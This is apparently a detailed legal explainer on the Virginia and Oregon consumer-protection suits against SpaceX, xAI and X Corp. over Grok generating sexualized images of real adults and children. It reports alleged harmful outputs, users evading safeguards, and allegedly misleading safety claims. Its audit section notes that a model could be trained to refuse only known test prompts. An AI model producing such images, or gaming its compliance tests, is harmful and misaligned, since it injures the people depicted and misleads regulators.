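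Jones himself brought up party politics, telling Politico that attorneys general have to step in "when Congress has refused to act in recent years because of Republican control," according to Raw Story. He is right that Congress has set no safety standards for image generators, but "refused to act" is an overstatement, since a Republican-controlled Congress passed the Take It Down Act. Jones also told Politico that he hopes other attorneys general will follow his lead, and blaming one party may make it harder to recruit Republicans.

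## What legal defences are open to the companies, and how have courts treated them in other Grok cases?

No court appears to have ruled on a motion to dismiss in a lawsuit over Grok's sexual images. In such a motion, the defendant asks a judge to end the case early because the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true. This is usually when a judge first rules on a company's main legal defenses. Judges in the Grok cases have so far decided preliminary matters, such as which court should hear a case and whether victims can stay anonymous, and the company has lost most of those disputes.

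SpaceX, SpaceXSI and X Corp. don't seem to have responded to the Virginia and Oregon complaints in court yet. Some of their arguments are easy to predict because Musk's companies have made them elsewhere. Several could remove a defendant or a legal theory from the cases, but none looks likely to end either case.

### Section 230 and the images Grok made

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. A person defamed in a post on X can therefore generally sue the author but not X.

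Section 230's protection depends on who provided the content. The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing the content, so one image can have two providers. If SpaceXSI is even partly responsible for creating an image, Section 230 doesn't protect it from a claim over that image.

The states can argue that when a user types a few words, Grok generates the details the user didn't specify, using a model that xAI trained and instructed. Baltimore takes this position in its complaint against xAI, which calls Grok "the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool."

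The companies would probably argue that the user supplied both the photograph and the unlawful idea. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but keeps it if it offers a neutral tool that users misuse. xAI's lawsuits against its own users fit the companies' argument, since in them xAI treats the user who typed the request as responsible. The Next Web pointed out that xAI was at the same time facing suits from plaintiffs who argued the opposite.

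The states have the stronger argument here, because Grok makes the fake for its user, while someone using an ordinary photo editor has to make it themselves. During the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 might not protect AI-generated content, but the Court did not decide the point, and no appeals court appears to have settled it since. In March, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identified the Tennessee teenagers' case as a possible test.

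### Section 230 and the posts X hosts

X Corp. has a stronger defense when a user makes a picture in the Grok app and then posts it on X, because X is then hosting a user's post, as it would any other photograph. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the federal appeals court that covers Virginia held that a service keeps its protection even after someone has told it about an unlawful post. A claim that X left users' pictures up for too long would therefore probably fail.

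Replies from the @grok account are different, because Musk's companies run the account and Grok made the images. Most of the published tallies of sexualized images cover these replies, which helps the states.

X has used Section 230 to challenge state laws on election deepfakes, with mixed results. Judge John Mendez ruled that a California law requiring platforms to remove such material violated the section, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. He said the platforms "don't have anything to do with these videos." In Minnesota, Judge Laura Provinzino threw out X's Section 230 claim against that state's law, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported. The outcomes may differ because Minnesota's law punishes people who share a deepfake, rather than requiring platforms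 to remove it. Mendez's reasoning would be hard to apply to a picture that X's own chatbot had made and posted.

Private plaintiffs sometimes lose to platforms at this stage. One suit against TikTok and YouTube failed twice, the second time through the *Order Granting Defendants' Joint Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Those companies mainly host other people's videos, so the result is more relevant to X's hosting than to Grok's image generation.

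### Section 230 and the companies' own promises

Both states have made a Section 230 defence harder by suing over what the companies told the public. Section 230 protects online services from liability for information provided by others, and X wrote its January announcement itself.

The Ninth Circuit has allowed claims of this kind. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a case from Oregon, a woman sued Yahoo over nude pictures of her that her former boyfriend had posted. The court held that Section 230 blocked her claim that Yahoo was negligent in not removing the pictures, but not her claim that Yahoo had broken a promise to remove them. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the same court let users sue an anonymous messaging app over its promise to unmask and ban bullies.

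A third ruling is better for the companies. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected a misrepresentation claim over a dating app's statement that it was designed to be safe and secure. The court read the statement as a general description of how Grindr moderated content rather than a specific promise. X could argue that "zero tolerance" is also a general description. The January announcement, however, is closer to Yolo's promise because it described specific measures for a particular account.

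Judges in Portland and Richmond don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit but may well find its reasoning useful. The three decisions also suggest the states should build their cases around the companies' most specific statements.

### What the First Amendment protects

The First Amendment limits what a state can do about some, but not all, of Grok's pictures. The Supreme Court has long protected sexual images of adults unless they are obscene, and this protection would generally cover pictures of people who don't exist. Musk has described Grok's intended limits in similar terms. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reproduces a January 14 post in which he wrote that, with adult content switched on, the tool should allow some nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)."

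Fake nude pictures of real adults are a harder case. An image is a form of expression, but the law can also protect the privacy and reputation of the person in it.

The Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that the Constitution does not protect sexual images made with real children. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), however, it struck down a ban on computer-made images that involved no real child. The Court did not decide whether altered photographs of real children are protected, and federal appeals courts have since generally upheld laws against them. A picture that Grok made from a real child's photograph would therefore be very hard to defend, but a picture of an invented child might be protected if it wasn't obscene.

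False advertising isn't protected either, since *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980) lets a government ban commercial speech that misleads people. This favors the states, whose claims are mostly about how the companies described a product. The companies could argue that a safety policy, or a post by Musk during a public controversy, isn't an advertisement. That argument would be weak for a statement about what Grok can and can't do, because a person might rely on that statement when deciding whether to use X.

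The companies would also have to show that Grok's output counts as speech. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, did not accept this argument from the chatbot company Character.AI in a case about a teenager's suicide. She wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech," Futurism reported. An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot's answers. The ruling came early in the case and concerned text rather than images. xAI could point out that the Supreme Court has protected new media as speech before, including video games.

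### How xAI has used the First Amendment

xAI set out a broad view of the Constitution in April, when it sued to stop Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. It accused the state of trying to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems," according to Mealey's' *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act* (2026). On this view, a developer's choices about how its model answers are a form of expression, and the government can't dictate them.

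That position could weaken the company's Section 230 defense. If Grok's answers express xAI's own choices, it is harder for the company to argue that users provided the content. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), holding that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were its own expression. Defendants can make conflicting arguments, but Jones and Rayfield would have good reason to quote the Colorado complaint.

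The company's First Amendment challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification tools is closer to the present dispute. The law allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation. Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend it (Klasfeld, *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, September 4, 2026). He found that xAI had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm and that the balance of harms "tips steeply" toward the state. He had earlier asked why the company waited three months to sue if the matter was so urgent (Techdirt, *Judge To xAI*, 2026).

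Frank did not decide whether the ban is constitutional, so xAI could still win. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, both thought parts of the law went too far. Techdirt, which is critical of Musk, also objected that the legislature had drafted it too broadly.

The consumer laws behind the November suits are much less vulnerable to this kind of challenge because they don't single out images or AI. Oregon's unconscionability theory is the most vulnerable part of either case because it covers the release of the tool as well as what the companies said about it. If Oregon won on that theory, the companies could argue that an order to block sexual images must not also block lawful pictures of invented adults.

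### Are the safety claims just sales talk?

Courts generally don't punish puffery, the legal term for vague boasts that no sensible customer would take as fact. The companies have a reasonable argument that "zero tolerance" is puffery, and a stronger one for "safe." The argument would be much weaker for X's January claim about technological measures, because a court can check whether those measures existed and what they did.

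Musk's January 14 post falls somewhere between the two. It clearly distinguished imaginary people from real ones, but it described what Grok was "supposed" to do. The company could argue that the post stated its rules without promising that Grok would always follow them.

A puffery defence is unlikely to defeat either case, because both complaints also rely on more specific statements. It could still reduce the number of statements that count as violations, which might significantly affect any penalties.

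### Do courts in Virginia and Oregon have authority over the companies?

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. A company can always be sued where it is incorporated or has its headquarters, which for these defendants means states such as Texas and Nevada. Elsewhere, the plaintiff has to show that the company deliberately did business in the state and that the claim relates to that business.

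X Corp. has already argued in another case, before a federal court in Virginia, that "Virginia-originated queries" to Grok did not give that court authority over the company. It relied on *Walden v. Fiore* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that the defendant itself must have created a connection with the state, and that the plaintiff's own connections to the state were not enough.

Jones can point to much more than a few queries, since X has millions of accounts in Virginia and sells subscriptions there. In *Ford Motor v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a company that regularly serves a state's market can be sued there when its product injures a resident, even if the product was first sold in another state. That ruling should help both attorneys general.

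X's January location block also helps the plaintiffs. X announced that it would apply different image rules in different places, so it would struggle to argue that it didn't know Grok reached Virginians. Baltimore argued in March that the companies could use internet addresses and other location tools to tell where their users were.

SpaceX has a better chance than the other companies of getting out of the cases on jurisdiction. It sells satellite internet service across the country, but that business is unrelated to Grok's images. The states would have to connect SpaceX itself, and not just its subsidiaries, to the distribution or promotion of Grok in Virginia and Oregon. Baltimore's complaint shows the difficulty. It explains separately why the court has authority over xAI and over X Corp., but refers to SpaceX only as one of the "Defendants" as a group. If SpaceX won on jurisdiction, the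 other companies would remain in the case.

### Could the companies move the cases to federal court?

A defendant can sometimes move a case from state to federal court, a step called removal. The companies generally have 30 days to do this after the states serve the complaints, so the deadline may not have passed by early December. They might prefer federal judges, who hear more Section 230 disputes, and the move would also delay the cases.

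*Baltimore City's Suit Against Musk Heads To Federal Court* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on May 28 that Baltimore's case was moving to federal court. Federal courts can hear large disputes between citizens of different states, and they treat a city as a citizen of the state it is in. A state, however, is not a citizen of any state, so the companies cannot use this ground to move the Virginia and Oregon cases to federal court if the states are the real plaintiffs.

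The companies could argue that the real plaintiffs are the consumers who would receive restitution. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about a state's lawsuit in *Mississippi ex rel. Hood v. AU Optronics* (2014), although it was interpreting a statute on mass lawsuits.

They could also try to move the cases to federal court by arguing that they depend on federal law. But the federal issue normally has to be part of the plaintiff's own claim, and Section 230 is a defense. In September, a federal judge sent Florida's consumer-protection suit against OpenAI back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Virginia and Oregon would have a good chance of the same result, though the process could delay their cases by months.

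### Does federal law prevent states from regulating AI?

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have passed a general law stopping states from regulating AI. The Take It Down Act does not expressly preempt state consumer-protection laws.

In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so the companies would still need to rely on an act of Congress or the Constitution. Trump also told officials to propose federal legislation, but not to override otherwise lawful state AI laws on child safety with it.

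When the administration gave more details of its approach in the spring, it included an exemption for general consumer-protection laws that can apply to AI developers, according to Technical.ly. The outlet concluded that federal officials were unlikely to challenge Baltimore's ordinance. The VCPA and the UTPA are also consumer-protection laws.

The Justice Department did side with xAI against Minnesota, arguing that the state's nudification ban went much further than comparable federal laws and could stifle AI technology, Klasfeld reports. That argument fits a statute written for AI tools far better than one that has applied to every kind of business for decades. The companies could raise preemption in Richmond and Portland, but it looks like one of their weakest defenses.

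### Baltimore's lawsuit

Baltimore sued the same group of companies on March 24, and its complaint is the closest model for the states' cases. The city's lawyers said it was the largest city to sue xAI over Grok's deepfakes, Insurance Journal reports. Baltimore accuses the companies of unfair and deceptive trade practices under its own consumer-protection ordinance and is asking for civil penalties, an injunction, restitution and the surrender of profits.

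Baltimore is suing under a law that bans "unfair" practices, so it can argue that the companies' decision to release the tool was itself illegal. Virginia can't make that argument, so Jones has to show that somebody was misled.

Baltimore also answers the claim that users broke the rules. It argues that X's and xAI's rules against such images were deceptive because the companies "themselves, are violating them through Grok." If a court accepts that Grok's conduct is the companies' conduct, they will find it much harder to blame users. The same reasoning would help the states counter a Section 230 defence and challenge the "zero tolerance" promise.

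The case was in federal court at the end of May. There seem to be no reports of a later ruling on a motion to dismiss or on sending the case back to Baltimore.

### The class actions and other private suits

The company was fighting at least 16 similar cases in state and federal courts by November 23, Raw Story reports, citing Politico. In some, it has argued that its safeguards are adequate and that individual users got around them. That argument may persuade a jury, but it is a poor basis for a motion to dismiss, because at that stage a judge has to assume the plaintiffs' account of the safeguards is true.

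The January class action has produced the most rulings. It began with a South Carolina woman who found that Grok had altered a fully clothed photograph of her to show her in a revealing bikini, according to Hendrix (2026). There are now four plaintiffs, including a man from New Jersey. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the fourth alleges her father used Grok to alter childhood pictures of her. The article does not say that she uses X.

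xAI wanted the plaintiffs to give their real names. On July 30 a judge let them stay anonymous, finding their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The company then tried to have the case paused during related criminal proceedings and moved to Texas. The judge refused both requests on September 28, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported.

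The transfer request relied on X's terms of service, which since November 2024 have required users to sue in northern Texas. xAI argued that the three plaintiffs with X accounts had accepted this requirement by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use the site. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that choosing that district was "a form of judge shopping."

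Courts have treated these clauses inconsistently. xAI noted that three judges in the same California district had enforced X's clause. But in August, a California judge in a privacy case refused to enforce the clause in Grok's own terms because its sign-up and chat screens did not make the terms conspicuous enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. xAI is also relying on such a clause against Ashley St. Clair. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reported that xAI asked a Texas court to let its suit against her continue.

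None of this should matter much in the Virginia and Oregon cases, because neither state is suing as a user who agreed to X's terms. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a worker's agreement to settle disputes privately did not stop a government agency from suing the employer, and the same reasoning should apply to a state.

The Tennessee teenagers filed their proposed class action on March 16. An amended complaint added two plaintiffs who say someone used their family photographs with Grok to make CSAM, and also named another developer, Stability AI. Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs' law firm, says Stability AI trained its downloadable models on CSAM and released them without adequate safeguards, so that others could build nudification apps on them. NPR reports that the plaintiffs want better protections as well as money.

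In August, a survivor of childhood abuse filed another proposed class action. She is suing under Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child-pornography crimes recover at least $150,000 per violation, according to Citizen Digital's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*. She also alleges that xAI feeds Grok's abusive images back into its training, as Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reported. If she could prove that, it would badly weaken any claim that Grok is a neutral tool, because the company would have chosen the material that shaped later pictures.

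St. Clair has also tried to get around Section 230 by arguing that Grok is a defective product and that its maker should be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. The states are suing under consumer laws that don't require them to win that argument.

### Which defenses the companies have raised

The companies may have made further arguments in court papers that have received no news coverage. Going by the reported cases, this is where each defense stands:

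| Defense | Have Musk's companies raised it? | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Section 230 | Yes, against election-deepfake laws; apparently not yet in a reported Grok image case | One win for the platforms in California, one loss in Minnesota |
| First Amendment | Yes, in xAI's own suits against Minnesota and Colorado | Judge Frank left Minnesota's ban in force without deciding the issue |
| Vague sales talk | Available | No reported ruling on Grok |
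| No jurisdiction | Yes, by X Corp. in a Virginia federal case involving Grok queries | No reported ruling |
| Removal to federal court | Yes, in Baltimore's case | The case moved; no reported ruling on sending it back |
| Federal preemption | Available; the Justice Department has argued that Minnesota's ban exceeds federal law | No reported ruling |
| Texas forum clause | Yes, in several private cases | Mixed, but a loss in the January class action |

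### What earlier rulings suggest for Virginia and Oregon

The most useful precedent is Virginia's own case against TikTok. In October 2025, the Richmond City Circuit Court held that Section 230, the First Amendment and federal preemption did not bar the state's consumer-protection claims, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*). Jones has filed in the same court under the same consumer-protection act, and the companies are likely to raise at least two of those three defenses.

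The ruling doesn't bind other Richmond judges. But Virginia's position on Section 230 looks stronger this time because Grok made the images in dispute, while TikTok mostly shows its users' videos.

State attorneys general have also got past summary judgment, which is a tougher test than a motion to dismiss because it comes after the two sides have exchanged evidence. In a case that Virginia and other states brought against Meta, a court denied the company summary judgment and sent the claims to trial, according to the Virginia Attorney General's Office's *ICYMI*. But those claims concern children's safety on social media, and the states' evidence doesn't show what SpaceX or xAI knew.

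Oregon has less precedent to rely on. No Oregon court appears to have ruled on a comparable claim against an AI company, and a judge would have to go further than the TikTok ruling did to accept the state's unconscionability theory. Its misrepresentation claim is safer, especially where Rayfield can cite a specific statement about Grok.

Both states will probably get past a motion to dismiss against SpaceXSI and X Corp., at least on their claims about specific safety promises. SpaceX has a fair chance of having the claims against it dismissed early, either for lack of jurisdiction or because it did not own the other companies in January.

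## What could the courts order if the states win?

Judges in Richmond and Portland could order the companies to pay civil penalties, give up profits and change how they run or describe Grok. The size of the penalties depends mostly on what counts as one violation, so the maximum for the same conduct could be less than a million dollars or several billion.

### What each state is asking for

| Request | Virginia | Oregon |
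|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | $2,500 for each willful violation | An amount for each violation, to be requested at trial |
| Injunction | An order against further violations of the VCPA | A permanent injunction |
| Disgorgement | "Ill-gotten gains" connected with the violations | Profits made from the tool |
| Legal costs | Yes | Yes, including attorney's fees |
| Total | Depends on the number of violations proven | More than $1 million |
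| Jury trial | No request reported | Yes |

Virginia's statute allows a penalty of up to $2,500, as Blair and Lewis report, so a judge could award less. Rankin reports the $2,500 as a flat sum. Virginia's penalties would go to its Literary Fund, which supports public schools.

Oregon's maximum is ten times as high, at $25,000 per willful violation, according to Public.Law's copy of *ORS 646.642*, which the legislature last amended in 1995. Silverman reports that Oregon's complaint gives a figure of "more than $1 million." Just 41 violations at the maximum rate would exceed $1 million, so the figure is a poor guide to how much the state hopes to win.

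Oregon's jury could decide whether the companies broke the law and did so willfully, but the statute leaves the amount to the court. The Oregon Legislature's *Oregon Revised Statutes Annotations* cite a 1980 ruling that the state has to show only that willfulness is more likely than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence.

Oregon also runs a small risk of having to pay SpaceX's legal fees. If a company offers a satisfactory written promise to comply before the state sues, and then wins the case, the state has to pay the company's lawyers. Neither side has said whether SpaceX made such an offer.

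### What counts as one violation?

At Virginia's maximum rate, 1,000 violations would cost the companies $2.5 million, and one million violations would cost them $2.5 billion. Neither state's law defines "violation" for this purpose, and no appeals court in Virginia or Oregon appears to have decided how to count violations by a free online service.

Counting **each false statement** as one violation fits the laws' wording best, since both forbid particular misrepresentations. It also produces the smallest penalty, because a policy page and a post on X might count as two violations no matter how many people read them.

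Counting **each user misled** fits Jones's description of the case as one about millions of Virginians with X accounts. According to Focal News, Oregon says in its complaint that hundreds of thousands of Oregonians have accounts and that state residents have downloaded the standalone app hundreds of thousands of times. The states couldn't just add those figures together, because many people probably have both an account and the app. The companies would also argue that an account holder who never saw a safety promise wasn't misled by it.

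Counting each image as a separate violation would be easy to explain to a jury, but it fits these laws poorly because an image isn't a false statement about a product. Oregon might be able to use this method for its claim about unconscionable tactics. Either state would then have to connect images to its own residents, but the published estimates are worldwide.

The table shows how much the choice matters. Its violation counts are made up for illustration, except for 30,000, which is 1 percent of the estimated 3 million sexualized images.

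| Unit | Number of violations | Virginia's maximum | Oregon's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each false statement | 20 | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Each image | 30,000 in each state | $75 million | $750 million |
| Each user misled | 2 million in Virginia, 300,000 in Oregon | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |

Courts in California have dealt with this question more often. In *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), a case about door-to-door encyclopedia sales, the state's supreme court counted the people the sellers had misled, not each lie they were told. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the marketing of surgical mesh, based largely on how many misleading materials the company circulated. Jones and Rayfield could cite both cases, but neither binds a judge in Richmond or Portland.

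Even if a court counted every user, it probably wouldn't impose the maximum for each one. The US Constitution bans excessive fines, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019) that the ban applies to states. A fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offense. The companies would have a reasonable argument against a $5 billion penalty if most of the users had lost no money and never seen any of the images. The states could answer that a small penalty would hardly deter a parent company with $51.3 billion in cash.

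### How would a court separate the profits from Grok's images?

Oregon wants SpaceX to give up any profits it made from the tool, according to *Oregon sues Musk company over tool on X* (Nanguneri, 2026). This remedy, called disgorgement, takes away what a company gained by breaking the law.

The companies may first question whether the courts can order them to pay their profits to the state. Virginia's law lets a judge restore money or property to identifiable people from whom a business acquired it unlawfully. Oregon's also covers money that people lost through an unlawful practice. Both laws fit refunds to subscribers better than a payment of profits to the state. Restitution may also do little for many of the people in the pictures, since they never paid the companies anything.

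If the court allows disgorgement, subscriptions are the easiest place to start. Virginia says the January paywall made abusive image generation "profitable," and the companies should know how many people subscribed after it began. Suppose 200,000 people worldwide subscribed that month, when X would normally have expected 150,000. The extra 50,000 would be a rough measure of the paywall's effect. If 2 percent of them lived in Virginia, the state's share would be only 1,000 subscriptions, and some of those people would have wanted Grok for something else.

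Advertising revenue is harder to separate. Grok's image tools were free in December, so any gain from them would have come mostly from extra traffic on X. The court would need an estimate of how much traffic the images brought, how much advertisers paid for it and how much of that revenue resulted from the companies' alleged deception. Any gain from users' data or a higher company valuation would be even harder to estimate.

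Federal courts usually accept a reasonable approximation of the profits and then expect the defendant to show what is wrong with it. A state judge could do the same, which would help the states because the companies have most of the records. But if the companies could deduct a share of what they spent training Grok, they might show that the image tool made no profit. Jones and Rayfield would presumably argue that only the direct costs of serving those users should count.

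These difficulties make civil penalties a better source of money for the states, because a judge can impose them without knowing what the companies earned.

### What could an injunction require?

The Oregon Department of Justice says the two states want "significant new protections," and the complaints and the January letter from the attorneys general suggest what those might be:

- filters on users' requests and on finished images, covering X, the app and the website;
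- outside testing before each major release;
- removal of existing abusive images, including copies at separate web addresses;
- a setting that lets X users stop Grok from editing their pictures;
- accurate public statements about what the safeguards cover and how often they fail.

The last of these is the easiest for a court to justify under consumer law, because it directly stops a deception. It might also be the least useful to victims, since the companies could comply without changing Grok.

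An order to install filters goes further, and the states would have to show that it was needed to stop the unlawful practice. Oregon has the better chance of getting one because it also challenges the decision to release Grok without adequate protections. But Oregon judges can refuse an injunction even after finding a violation, according to the Oregon Legislature's case notes. The companies would probably argue that they have already fixed the problem. The states' best answer is their allegation that Grok could still make such images in November.

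An injunction also has to be clear enough for a company to know whether it is complying. An order to "use adequate safeguards" would lead to disputes over what counts as adequate, and no developer can guarantee that its model will "never produce a nonconsensual image." A more practical order would set a maximum failure rate in a specified test and require SpaceX to fix Grok quickly when it exceeded that rate.

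### How could the states check compliance?

An independent auditor could send Grok a large set of prohibited requests and count how many it fulfills. If Grok refused all of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, its true failure rate on requests of that kind would probably be below 0.3 percent. That would be a large improvement on January, when Reuters reporters succeeded in most of their attempts.

The auditor would need to test each product separately and repeat the tests after every new image model. The test requests would have to stay secret, because a company that knew them could train Grok to refuse those and little else. Testers can't legally try to generate CSAM, so the auditor would have to rely on substitutes, company records and reports from child-protection groups.

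Violating an injunction would bring further penalties. Under ORS 646.642, a company that does so willfully can owe Oregon up to $25,000 per violation, and the court keeps control of the case so that the state can return to seek the penalty. Virginia's limit is $5,000 per violation. An injunction should specify how to count violations, or the parties could repeat the dispute over whether to count users or images.

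### Would an order apply outside Virginia and Oregon?

A state court with authority over a company can order it to act outside the state. But the US Supreme Court explained in *BMW v. Gore* (1996) that a state can't use its own law to punish conduct that is lawful where it happens. Judges in Richmond and Portland would probably therefore limit their orders to users, victims or business in their own states.

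X has already announced location-based limits on Grok, so it might apply an order only to users in the two states. That wouldn't protect a Virginian whose picture is edited by someone in Texas. Jones could ask for an order that covers images of Virginians wherever the user is, but Grok usually can't determine from a photograph where the person in it lives.

A worldwide change would be simpler to run and would protect people better. The companies might choose it for those reasons, especially if other states sued, but they could also decide that a less restricted product elsewhere was worth the extra work.

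### What happened in the states' case against Meta?

The best recent comparison is the case that Virginia, Oregon and other states brought against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They accused Meta of deliberately designing features to addict young users while assuring the public that the platforms were safe. According to HackerNoon's *Virginia Attorney General Targets Meta for Consumer Protection Violations*, Virginia alleged willful violations of three paragraphs of the VCPA. The same three seem to fit its claims about Grok.

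The states sued Meta in October 2023 after a multiyear investigation. The court refused to dismiss key claims in 2025 and denied Meta summary judgment in June 2026, and both it and an appeals court then refused to delay the trial, according to *Attorney General Jones Issues Statement at Start of Trial Against Meta* from the Virginia Attorney General's Office. Opening statements were due on August 18, and the office expected the trial to last six to eight weeks.

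It lasted about one. On August 26, before Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had testified, the attorneys general announced a settlement covering 47 states, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026). The maximum was $16.8 billion, according to *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026). Jones valued the agreement at $353 million for Virginia. That equals the maximum VCPA penalty for 141,200 violations, although the settlement also resolved other claims and did not use that calculation.

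Meta also agreed to product changes, including a "hard cap" on daily use, no push notifications during weekday school hours, stronger age checks and better parental controls. A judge might have hesitated to write such detailed rules under a consumer law. SpaceX could likewise agree to filters, audits and user controls that Virginia would struggle to win in a judgment.

The amount Meta settled for is a poor guide to what SpaceX might pay. Meta faced most of the country's attorneys general, years of collected evidence and a trial already under way. Virginia and Oregon have much less bargaining power unless many more states join them. Because Meta settled, the court also had no reason to decide how to count violations, the question that most affects how much SpaceX could owe in the Grok cases.

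The Meta case is a better guide to timing. It took 34 months from filing to settlement, and at that pace the Grok cases would settle in September 2029. They could finish sooner because each has only one state as plaintiff, or later if the companies spend months trying to move them to federal court.

### What happens next?

Each state must next serve its complaint by formally delivering it to each defendant. A company normally has 21 days after service to respond in Virginia and 30 days in Oregon. If the states served the companies on November 23, the first deadlines would be December 14 and December 23. Later service would push those dates back, and lawyers often agree to extensions.

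The companies will probably ask the judges to dismiss the cases. If the judges allow any claims to proceed, the two sides will exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. In Oregon, the companies could then ask for summary judgment. Virginia restricts the use of witness depositions in summary judgment requests, so a claim that isn't dismissed there is more likely to go to trial or be settled.

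No hearing or trial dates appear to have been announced in either case. Neither state is reported to have asked for a temporary injunction, so the companies may not have to change Grok while the lawsuits continue.
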